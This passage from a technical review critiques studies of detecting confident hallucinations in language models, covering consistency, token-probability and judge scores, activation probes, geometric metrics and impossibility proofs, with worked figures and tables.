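| Llama, PopQA | 29% | 49% Knotted, 23% Entrenched | Judge |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 23% | 40% Confabulation, 36% Knotted | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 31% | 53% Drift | Consistency |
| GPT-4o, PopQA | 52% | 70% Confabulation | Consistency |
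| Gemini, TriviaQA | 50% | About 80% Confabulation | Consistency |

Only the first row clearly fits the prediction. On GPT-4o's PopQA answers, at least 36% of all errors (70% of 52%) got past the judge but not the consistency detector. Chauhan counts this as support for the grid, but also describes Confabulation as a cell where consistency cannot help, which contradicts the grid. The figures support adding a consistency detector to a judge because the judges missed many errors where the model's answers varied, whereas the grid assumes that an accurate judge catches errors in every cell.

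Chauhan also finds that the judge and token-probability detectors disagree less on HaluEval for GPT-4o (0.137) than for Llama (0.352), and suggests that GPT-4o shares more misconceptions with its judge. A simpler explanation is that both detectors consisted of GPT-4o grading its own answers, since the best judge for GPT-4o on HaluEval was GPT-4o and the best token-probability score was P(True).

The second test uses labels that come with the datasets. Chauhan predicted that unanswerable questions and questions about popular entities would mostly produce Entrenched answers, that adversarial questions would mostly produce Entrenched or Knotted answers, and that questions about rare entities would mostly produce Confabulation. In all twelve combinations of model and label, the most common cell was one Chauhan had predicted. This held in eleven of the twelve when each threshold was set using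 different answers from the ones it sorted.

The results for rare entities are fairly convincing. Between 38% and 50% of the answers fell in Confabulation, and for GPT-4o and Gemini the pattern differed clearly from the pattern for moderately popular entities. The results for popular entities are weak because there were only 45 such questions, and only Llama's answers to them differed clearly from its answers about less popular entities.

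This test sorts correct answers as well as wrong ones. Correct answers are often consistent and confident, so they fall in the same cell as entrenched errors. That cell holds 87% of Llama's answers about popular entities, which may simply be because Llama answered many of those questions correctly. Chauhan notes that restricting the test to wrong answers would be more conservative, but the reported figures include correct answers too.

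### The claimed universal blind spot

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, which includes 1,032 questions that three analysts with access to search engines all judged unanswerable. Chauhan used 500 of these questions and counted every reply that did not express uncertainty as a confident fabrication.

| SelfAware result | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
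|---|---|---|---|
| Replies graded as fabrications | 92.8% | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| Replies graded correct, out of 500 | 36 | 47 | 60 |
| Best consistency AUROC | 0.587 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Best token-probability AUROC | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.510 |
| Best judge AUROC | 0.578 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| AUROC of P(True) | 0.447 | 0.331 | 0.510 |
| AUROC of the judge alone and three ensembles | 0.54–0.61 | 0.45–0.51 | 0.41–0.50 |

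For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. P(True) scored 0.331 on this dataset, down from 0.675 on TriviaQA. Combining scores gave no clear improvement, though it had helped at least slightly on every other dataset.

Chauhan attributes the low scores to the model making up an answer when it has none and repeating it confidently. The samples then agree, the token probabilities are high, and a judge with similar training has the same gap in its knowledge. Chauhan therefore concludes that output-based detectors must fail on such questions "by construction". This claim is much stronger than the scores alone support, because it rules out every way of using these signals.

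### What counted as a correct reply

The study graded replies by searching them for set phrases, such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "no definitive answer", and counted any reply without a listed phrase as a fabrication. This rule is doubtful for SelfAware. When Yin and colleagues sorted 100 of its unanswerable questions by type, 27% were purely subjective, 25% had no scientific consensus and 23% were philosophical. One question in the dataset is whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest part of the sea. "I'd choose the sea" states no false fact, and "That depends on what you enjoy" is a sensible reply, but neither contains any of the phrases quoted above. The 88–93% is therefore the share of replies without a recognised hedge, and the share that asserted something false or unsupported could be much lower.

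The phrase "by construction" is also wrong, at least as a claim about everything in the output, because the grading rule uses only the text of the reply. A detector that ran the same phrase search would have an AUROC of 1. It would be useless on TriviaQA, where it would flag nearly every correct answer, but it works on SelfAware because we already know that the questions have no answer. The tested detectors did not measure whether a question could be answered.

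Several of the scores also separated hedged from unhedged replies, but in the wrong direction. GPT-4o's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.331, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.40, so hedged replies usually scored lower than unhedged ones. This may be because P(True) is measured by asking the model whether its reply correctly answers the question, and "I don't know" arguably doesn't. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.669, but a detector would need a way to determine when to reverse it, because on TriviaQA the score runs in the right direction.

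The ensemble result is narrower than it sounds for the same reason. Chauhan writes that no choice of weights moves the AUROC on SelfAware outside 0.41 to 0.61, but the test covered only four strategies: the best judge alone, that judge with the best token-probability score, that judge with the best consistency score, and a weighted average of the top three scores. Reversing GPT-4o's P(True) beats all four, though the choice to reverse it relies on having seen the results. The ensemble method that Bouchard and Chauhan describe keeps every weight between 0 and 1, so it can ignore a misleading score but can't reverse it.

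There is little direct evidence that the replies were repeatable. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the best consistency score was exact match, which was 0 for every reply because no other sample had the same wording. The threshold still put all 500 replies in the two high-consistency cells, so the reported shares in the Entrenched cell, 72% and 71%, depend only on token confidence. The replies may have agreed in meaning, but exact match can't show this. For Llama, which had a more informative consistency score, about 35% of replies fell in the low-consistency cells.

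Chauhan extends the claim to questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, such as those about events after its training. SelfAware does not test this. The PopQA questions about rare entities are a closer test, and the most common cell for them was Confabulation, which all three kinds of signal are supposed to catch.

How often models make up an answer also depends on the prompt. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gave models a prompt that allowed them to decline. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined 49.8% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 63.8% and DeepSeek-V3 72.1%. In the DECK study, the models expressed recognised uncertainty in only 7% to 12% of replies. The models and grading differ, so the prompt may not account for the whole gap, but Kim and colleagues saw a similar change when they told models they could say "I don't know".

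### Why the judges failed

According to the grid, only a judge should catch entrenched errors, but the best judge AUROC on SelfAware was 0.578. The judges accepted nearly everything. The consistency detector flagged no replies from GPT-4o or Gemini, so the number of disagreements between it and a judge equals the number of supposed fabrications the judge flagged. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 20 of 453 for GPT-4o and 21 of 440 for Gemini.

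Chauhan attributes this to a shared knowledge gap, but the judges' instructions could also explain it. The study used a five-point rating, and the template in CVS Health's *Likert Scale Judge* runs from "completely incorrect" to "completely correct", with no instruction to check whether the question has an answer. A judge could reasonably rate a thoughtful opinion about space travel as mostly correct and "I don't know" lower, the reverse of the study's grading. According to CVS Health's *uqlm.judges.judge.LLMJudge*, the software also accepts custom templates and extra context, so a judge could check answerability first. The DECK study does not report testing this.

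Failing to recognise that a question has no answer is also different from not knowing an answer that exists. Yin and colleagues tested whether models expressed uncertainty about the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset and not about the answerable ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. On 100 questions, GPT-4 scored 75.5% and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. Flagging every question would score about 47% on the full dataset. A model from 2023 could therefore recognise many unanswerable questions when told how to respond to them, which makes it less likely that the newer judges failed only because they could not recognise such questions.

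### A weak signal in the activations

Chauhan also checked whether Llama's activations contained a signal that the output scores had missed. Chauhan trained probes on the activations at the last token of each TriviaQA answer to separate right answers from wrong ones, then tested the probes on SelfAware. The first probe, on the last layer of a compressed version of the model, had an AUROC of 0.44. Chauhan then repeated the test on the uncompressed model at four of its 32 layers.

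| Layer | Trained and tested on TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on SelfAware (95% interval) | Trained and tested on SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 (0.54–0.72) | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 (0.38–0.57) | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.55 |
| 32 (last) | 0.74 | 0.43 (0.33–0.52) | 0.57 |

After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8's result remains distinguishable from chance, and the lower bound of its interval is then 0.51. Chauhan treats this as weak evidence that the failure does not extend to all of the model's activations, and does not propose layer 8 as a usable detector.

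The chance-level results are no more reliable. Llama gave only 36 replies that counted as correct, so the probes trained on SelfAware had 18 such examples for training and 18 for testing. The probes trained on TriviaQA had plenty of examples, but they learned to separate right facts from wrong ones, while SelfAware's labels separate hedged replies from unhedged ones. A probe can fail to transfer between these tasks even if the last layer contains all the information needed to tell whether a question has an answer.

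### Abstaining before scoring

Chauhan proposes handling such questions before any detector scores the reply. A filter would recognise questions outside the model's scope and either decline to answer them or look up outside information. This fits the evidence well, because the missing measurement concerns the question. But the filter would also be a detector, with its own misses and false alarms, and the DECK study does not build or test one.

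Results from Liang and colleagues illustrate how difficult the task is. They trained Abstain-R1, a model with three billion parameters, using rewards for both kinds of question. For an answerable question, the model gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 point for "I don't know". For an unanswerable question, it gained 0.3 points for "I don't know", or 1 point if it also identified what was missing. On their own mixed test set, training raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share of answerable questions it declined from 18.8% to 20.4%. When trained without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions and 36.2% of the answerable ones. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without this training, declined 58.4% of the unanswerable questions and 10.9% of the answerable ones.

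If a filter performed like Abstain-R1, about a third of unanswerable questions would still reach the detectors, and users would get no answer to a fifth of answerable questions. These rates would also depend on the type of question. Before training, the same model declined 82.3% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware but only 9.4% of those in the mixed set, which includes mathematics problems and medical cases with missing information. A filter tuned on SelfAware could therefore miss most of the unanswerable questions in another deployment.

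Declining to answer is not always the best response. Someone who asks whether there is life elsewhere in the universe may prefer a summary of the debate to a refusal, and a detector would still have to check the facts in that summary. Looking up information helps when the answer exists but the model has not learned it. The analysts who judged the SelfAware questions unanswerable could use search engines, so a search could at most confirm that a question is open.

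## Confident errors inside the model's activations

A confidently wrong answer can match correct answers in agreement and token probability but come from a different internal computation. In that case, a probe could detect an error that output-only detectors miss. Results so far are mixed. Tan and colleagues' probes separated repeated errors from correct answers fairly well, but most of Chauhan's were close to chance on unanswerable questions. To interpret such results, we need to know what a probe has learned to detect.

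### How researchers train a probe

After marking a model's answers right or wrong, researchers choose a layer and a token and save the numbers that the layer computes at that token. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used the 15th layer and the last token of the answer for its probes. It took up to 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, fitted each probe on 70% of them and tested it on the rest.

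A linear probe's weighted sum is

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h values are activations, the w values are weights and b is a constant. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 1, and a constant of 0.2, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2. A positive score means "probably wrong". A common variant, logistic regression, converts the score to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which here is 0.55. Fitting adjusts the weights until most wrong answers score above zero and most right answers below it.

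Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, so a probe trained on 1,400 answers has more weights than examples. It could almost always separate its training answers perfectly, even if the labels were random, so only its results on answers outside the training set are informative.

### Topic and familiarity

Even good results on new questions can be misleading if the questions come from the same dataset the probe was trained on. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about football and gets 90 wrong, then answers 100 about chemistry and gets 10 wrong. A probe that detects only the topic scores every football answer 1 and every chemistry answer 0. A random wrong answer outscores a random right one 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC within either topic is 0.5, and the probe would probably be useless on a history dataset.

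Familiarity with the subject of a question can have the same effect, because models tend to know more about famous people. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata. For a group containing 84% of Llama 3 8B's errors, views of the person's Wikipedia page separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.87, even though page views contain no information about the answer the model gave. A probe with a similar AUROC might only be measuring how well the model knows the person, which would not help detect a confident error about someone famous.

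### Errors on questions the model can answer

Researchers had proposed before these studies that activations contain information about truth that the output lacks. Azaria and Mitchell argued in 2023 that a model's internal state reveals when the model states something false. According to *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Burns and colleagues (2023) developed a method that uses activations to answer yes-no questions without labels.

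Some of the best recent support comes from experiments that roughly control for familiarity. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They sampled six answers to each question and kept only the questions for which all six were correct. They then asked those questions again after a harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

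Simhi and colleagues extended this to more prompts in *HACK*. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and accurate. Across three models, new prompts produced errors on about 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions the models knew and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions, another factual question set. Kim and colleagues would call these errors correctable, since another prompt gets the right answer.

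Between 9% and 43% of these errors counted as "certain", depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The threshold for certainty was the value that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is the value that maximises Youden's J. A certainty-based detector therefore misses "certain" errors even at its best threshold, but the model's confidence in them may be modest. In one experiment from the earlier study, the threshold for Mistral 7B was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

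The probe caught nearly as large a share of high-certainty errors as of errors in general. Methods based on certainty caught most errors overall but far fewer of the high-certainty ones. Their weaker result is partly circular, because the researchers selected those errors for their high certainty and did not use the probe to select them. Adding more high-certainty errors to the training data further improved the probe's results on them. The model's familiarity with the questions is unlikely to explain much of the probe's success, because the right and wrong answers all came from questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six.

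Probes trained on answers to one set of prompts also worked on answers to another. In the tests on Llama, they lost less than five percentage points. But the questions came from the same source, so this does not test whether a probe would work on a new topic.

Another experiment tested whether the model still had access to the right answer when it gave a wrong one. The researchers averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, and added five times the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The right answer seems to have been available in at least some cases. Part of the gap may arise because answers to known questions change easily, as a new introduction was enough to turn them from right to wrong.

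Errors that a model makes with certainty on questions it knows are also a small class. Llama answered 15,829 TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts but got about 5% of them (roughly 825) wrong under the more realistic prompts. It never answered another 7,356 correctly. If it also gets all of those wrong under the new prompts, errors on known questions make up about a tenth of the combined total, and the ones made with certainty make up at most about 4% of that total.

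### Errors that use the same recall as correct answers

Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and that it can do so and still be wrong. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama is associated with Chicago, but he was not born there.

To find such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name in each question and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that the answer depended strongly on the name. They called the other errors "unassociated". Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

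They then trained a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested it on 200 of each. The table compares the probes' AUROCs for Llama with those of signals that don't use activations.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
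| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Token probability does not distinguish associated errors from correct answers at all, so these errors count as confident here. The best probe reaches 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the activations contain some information that token probability lacks, but too little for most uses. In a test at one threshold, detection caught 60% of associated errors and falsely flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the figures were 87% and 7.5%.

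Part of the contrast follows from how the errors were sorted. Associated errors are those that depend on the name about as strongly as correct answers do, so signals that measure this dependence should separate the two poorly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attention, but point out that corrupting the activations of the name or of the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, although the sorting used neither measurement.

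Even the 0.69 may overstate how well the probe detects errors. The dataset mixes four kinds of question. If the model makes more associated errors about fathers than about birth dates, for example, a probe could score higher by recognising the kind of question.

The researchers also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore declined questions about as often when they led to associated errors as when it had answered them correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that led to them. This is stronger evidence than a failed linear probe, because the training could change how every layer processed the question.

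Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. For the people with the most page views, associated errors made up 14% of answers and about 29% of errors, compared with about 1% of errors for the least viewed. If users mostly ask about popular subjects, the 16% average understates how often they see these errors.

These findings may be compatible with the better results in *HACK*, where the model could produce the right answer, so its wrong answer conflicted with something it could recall. Cheang and colleagues labelled each question from a single answer, and in many cases the model may never have learned the right answer. A probe might detect the conflict without detecting falsehood in general. Researchers could test this by checking which associated errors the model can correct under another prompt, then comparing the probe's results on those errors with its results on the rest.

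### What geometric scores measure

Some detectors calculate a fixed statistic from the activations instead of training a probe. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) tested three of these detectors on text with controlled error types.

The first two statistics start from a table of similarities between the activations of every pair of tokens in the text. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₘ for m tokens, measure how far the activations spread in different directions.

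- The **hidden score** is the average of log λᵢ. It is higher when the activations fill a larger volume.
- **Matrix entropy** is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of their sum. It is 0 if all the activations lie along one direction and log m if they spread evenly over m directions.
- The **attention score** is the average logarithm of the attention that each token gives to itself.

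The test text followed a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list. To create errors, the researchers changed the number, answered a different question, cut the reply short, or repeated it with conflicting numbers. They also counted a correct answer containing "probably" as a hallucination, which is a much broader definition than usual. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct processed the text but did not write any of it.

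The table gives the AUROCs for the most severe version of each error.

| Statistic | Wrong number: maths | Wrong number: history | Wrong number: counting | Wrong number: all topics | Conflicting repeats: all topics | Cut short: all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

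Each figure comes from whichever of the 32 layers gave the highest AUROC, so the results somewhat overstate detection performance. The best layer for detecting wrong numbers was near the end of the network in maths, but often near the middle in history and counting.

Pooling the topics lowers the AUROC because typical scores differ between topics. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 2 in maths, while in history a right answer scores 5 and a wrong answer scores 6. The AUROC is 1 within each topic but only 0.75 when they are combined, because the wrong maths answer scores below the right history answer. Differences between topics make useful scores look bad here, whereas in the football example they made a useless probe look good.

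Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They changed the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, scored each copy, and measured how many standard deviations the original's score was from the copies' average. For the smallest numerical errors, this raised the pooled AUROC to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. The method requires a detector to find the answer in the text and generate plausible alternatives, which is easier for numbers than for most facts.

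As with GPT-4o's P(True), an AUROC far below 0.5 means the score is informative but reversed. At 0.03, the hidden score separates contradictory replies from correct ones almost perfectly. In maths, matrix entropy did the same for replies cut short, with an AUROC of 0.00. Text length may explain much of this. Contradictory replies are longer because they repeat the template, and truncated ones are shorter. The maximum matrix entropy rises with the number of tokens. Repetition should lower the hidden score because similar activations add little volume, and a longer text gives each token more positions to attend to. A detector could flag unusually high and low scores, but it would probably raise more false alarms.

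Llama did not write the answers, so the experiment also provides little evidence about Llama's own confident errors. Llama may have been able to calculate 46 × 53, and then a wrong product in the text would conflict with what it had learned. That conflict might not exist if Llama had produced the wrong product itself.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe's failure shows only that one kind of rule, fitted to one set of labelled answers, found no useful difference at one place in the network. The information could be in another layer. Cheang and colleagues took their last-token activations from the final layer, but in the geometric study the middle layers were often better for history. A linear probe could also miss a more complicated pattern, or have too few examples to learn a subtle one. Chauhan's TriviaQA probes were also tested on a different kind of label than they were trained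 on.

With the same amount of training data, the last-token probe scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones, so neither the layer nor the number of examples was inadequate in general. Together with the failed attempt to train the model to decline, this makes it less likely that a simple, strong signal for associated errors existed.

Other tools read activations without a classifier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey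 (2026) writes that monitoring activations directly is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. However, if a model confidently holds a misconception, even a faithful description might only restate it.

The hardest case is a model that learned "Sydney" as Australia's capital in the same way it learned "Paris" as France's. Its activations for the two answers would still differ, because the questions differ. A probe trained on the Australian question could memorise that this answer is wrong, but that would not help it detect a similar mistake about Brazil. To be useful, a probe needs a rule that also works on questions outside its training data. Failed probes can make such a rule seem less likely, but can't show that none exists.

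## Proofs that some errors cannot be detected

A proof can rule out detectors that nobody has tried, which experiments can't do. Such proofs usually describe two situations in which a detector observes exactly the same thing, but the model's answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Statisticians call these situations observationally equivalent. If x is everything the detector observes and f(x) is the probability that it flags the answer, then f(x) is the same in both situations. The detector therefore flags the wrong answer as often as the right one, so its recall equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold and its AUROC is 0.5, whatever rule it uses.

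Chauhan's claim that detectors must fail on unanswerable questions "by construction" would need an argument of this kind. Such arguments exist for detectors that read only text, those that learn only from correct statements, and those that compare a model's answers before and after an edit. Each rests on assumptions that limit what it proves about real detectors.

### One question in two worlds

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) consider a supervisor who sees only a model's text. In their example, someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A, the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B, neither the researcher nor the study exists, and an honest model declines to answer.

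They define honesty with a margin ε. If a question has an answer, an honest model gives a correct reply with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has none, the model declines with probability at least 1 − ε. A model that receives only the question has the same probabilities in both worlds, so being honest in both would require

P(correct reply) + P(declining) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.8. But no reply can do both, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same contradiction arises for any ε below 0.5. Mason and Anand call this result representational impossibility.

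The theorem is about the model's behaviour, not detectors, but no detector that reads only text can tell its two worlds apart. If the model states a plausible conclusion, its words are the same in world A, where they may be true, and in world B, where they are invented.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the model stays the same when the world changes. If the study existed, the training data might have included it, and the model would then have different weights. The theorem therefore applies to facts that the training data didn't settle, for example because they are too obscure or too recent. It doesn't show how common such facts are. It also doesn't rule out a model that is honest in the actual world, since a model that always declines to answer the Yamamoto question is honest in world B.

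### What token entropy can't reveal

Mason and Anand propose getting around the impossibility by having models export the entropy of each token's probability distribution along with the text. This doesn't help with the Yamamoto question. Entropy depends only on the question, the model's weights and the tokens written so far, which are the same in both worlds, so the entropy is the same too. The same argument applies to token probabilities, agreement between samples and activations.

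Mason and Anand partly agree in their own account of the remedies. They write that access to the state of the world, for instance through retrieved documents or a database, avoids representational impossibility, while they offer entropy as an answer to a separate theorem about training. But they also say that representational impossibility holds even for a model that retrieves documents, as long as the supervisor sees only text. This can't be right for the theorem as stated, because such a model no longer depends on the question alone.

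The theorem about training, which they call learnability impossibility, allows the model to receive documents. A supervisor rewards its replies but can spend only a limited amount on checking each one. The proof goes as follows:

1. The model states a plausible conclusion for Yamamoto's study, and checking it would exceed the budget in both worlds.
2. The supervisor therefore sees the same question, the same reply and no check result in either world.
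3. The reward depends only on what the supervisor sees, so it is the same in both worlds.
4. Equal rewards produce equal expected changes to the model's weights, so training can't teach the model to give this reply in world A and decline in world B.

Mason and Anand used the proof checker Lean to verify the argument only through the step showing that the changes to the weights are equal. The conclusion about what the model can learn is informal and doesn't follow in general. From other questions, which the supervisor can check, a model could learn to answer when a document supports the claim and to decline otherwise, and then do the same on the Yamamoto question. Even the equal changes depend on an assumption that may not hold in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the changes also depend on the documents the model received, which may differ between the worlds.

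The proof also depends on the check being impractical whether the study is real or invented, but confirming a real study is often much easier than ruling out an invented one. If a supervisor can normally find a real study within two minutes, a failed two-minute search is evidence that the study doesn't exist.

In this setting, entropy could help the supervisor only if the model's input differs between the worlds. If retrieval returns different documents, the same reply may have different entropy, and the supervisor could reward it accordingly. But the supervisor would need some checked examples to learn which entropy values go with true replies. If retrieval returns the same documents, the entropy is the same and the proof still holds.

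### Adding more judges

Mason and Anand prove that adding a judge to check the supervisor, then another to check that judge, does not solve the problem if each judge receives only the output of the one before. Suppose the first judge reads the Yamamoto reply and passes on "plausible, 0.8". The reply is the same text in both worlds, so the second judge receives the same message in both, and so does every later judge. Random scoring makes no difference, because each score has the same probability in both worlds.

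The lemma does not apply to a later judge that rereads the original answer. That judge may notice a wrong sum that the first one overlooked, which is a common reason for using several judges. But a later judge still can't tell the two Yamamoto worlds apart unless it has information from outside the text, such as a search result or something it learned about the study in training.

### The 200-question experiment

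Mason and Anand also put 200 questions to four models with four to eight billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half the questions had known answers, including odd facts such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. The other half had no known answers because they were about invented people, events and references, or things nobody could know, such as future events.

The models' self-reported confidence was higher for their fabrications than for their correct answers. As a sign of correctness, it had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. Reversing the score would give 0.64 to 0.72. The models' text therefore contained useful information about errors, but it would have misled a supervisor who trusted confident answers.

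Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 over all four models. This figure measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, which is not quite the same as separating right replies from wrong ones. On five other models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

Mason and Anand then tested how much each signal would help a team that can check only some of the replies. The team uses the signal to choose which 10%, 20% or 30% to check, and replaces any fabrication it finds with a refusal. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The row for random checking is a calculation that assumes every error found counts as repaired.

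| How the team chooses replies to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length of reply | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy beat length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. On the same assumption about repairs, checking the 30% of replies chosen by entropy removed about 60% of the errors, compared with 49% for length. But the comparison favours entropy, because Mason and Anand had balanced the test set so that right and wrong replies in each category had similar lengths, which weakens length as a signal.

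Invented citations, which the models wrote fluently, had lower entropy than real ones, so the entropy detector flagged real citations more readily than invented ones. Adding a lookup of whether the cited source exists helped slightly at the two larger budgets. The paper is inconsistent about whether fabrications usually have higher or lower entropy. One chart shows high entropy for plausible fabrications, but according to the caption of another, fabricated replies have lower entropy than factual ones. Anyone using entropy to detect fabrications would first need to establish which is true on their own data.

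The experiment does not test either impossibility theorem. The theorems compare the same question in two worlds, but the experiment used different questions for the answerable and unanswerable cases. A text-only judge with enough knowledge could have recognised that many of the people and events were invented. The results are evidence that entropy is useful for choosing which replies to check.

### Learning only from correct statements

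It can also be impossible for a detector to determine whether a given model produces any false statements if the detector learns from a stream of true statements and never sees one marked as false.

This is exactly as hard as language identification in the limit, a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) describes the set-up. A "language" is any set of strings, so it can stand for the set of all true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is correct. It receives the strings in the correct language one at a time, in any order, and every string in that language eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

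Their simplest example of a collection that defeats every learner uses whole numbers, and it works just as well with numbered statements. Suppose there are infinitely many statements, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. A model asserts them all. The detector must eventually settle on "hallucinates" if one statement is false, or on "does not hallucinate" if all are true. Someone who wants to defeat it can choose the order of the examples as follows:

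1. Show statements 2, 3, 4 and so on, but leave out 1. This is what the detector would see if statement 1 were false, so a working detector must eventually answer "hallucinates". Suppose it does so after statement 50.
2. Show statement 1, then continue with 52, 53 and 54, leaving out 51. Everything so far fits a world in which only 51 is false, so the detector must answer "hallucinates" again at some later point, perhaps after statement 80.
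3. Show statement 51, leave out 81, and continue in the same way for ever.

Every statement appears eventually, so the complete stream is valid for the world in which all the statements are true. In that world the detector keeps returning to "hallucinates" and never settles on the right verdict. The same construction works against any detector, because the person choosing the order can wait for the detector's answers before choosing what comes next.

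In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which identification is possible. Each candidate set must have a tell-tale, which is a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside the set contains in full. The set of all the numbered statements has no tell-tale, because any finite group of them is also consistent with some other statement being false. Many richer collections also fail the condition, including the regular languages, one of the simplest families of string patterns in computer science.

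### Why detection is as hard as identification

The equivalence has a proof in each direction. If a learner can identify the set of true statements, building a detector is easy. The detector runs the learner and checks more and more of the model's possible outputs against the learner's current guess of that set. Once the guess is correct, the detector will eventually find any false output, because it won't be in the guessed set.

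The other direction uses a detector to identify the true set. The learner first discards every candidate set that lacks a statement it has already seen. This eventually removes any given candidate that is missing a true statement, but not one that contains all the true statements and some false ones as well. To remove those, the learner runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating it as a model that asserts exactly the statements in that set. The detector eventually flags the candidates that contain false statements and clears the true set. The learner picks the first remaining candidate on its list that the detector has cleared.

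A detector that worked for every collection would therefore solve an identification problem that, by Angluin's condition, is unsolvable for many collections. Correct examples aren't enough for these collections, even though the proof assumes that the detector can check whether any statement belongs to a candidate set and whether the model would produce it.

Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The stream now contains every possible statement, each marked true or false. The detector answers "does not hallucinate" until it sees a statement that is marked false and that the model produces, and from then on it answers "hallucinates". If the model produces any false statement, that statement will eventually appear with its label. If it doesn't, the detector always answers "does not hallucinate". In the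 numbered example, the detector only has to wait for the statement marked false.

### What "in the limit" leaves out

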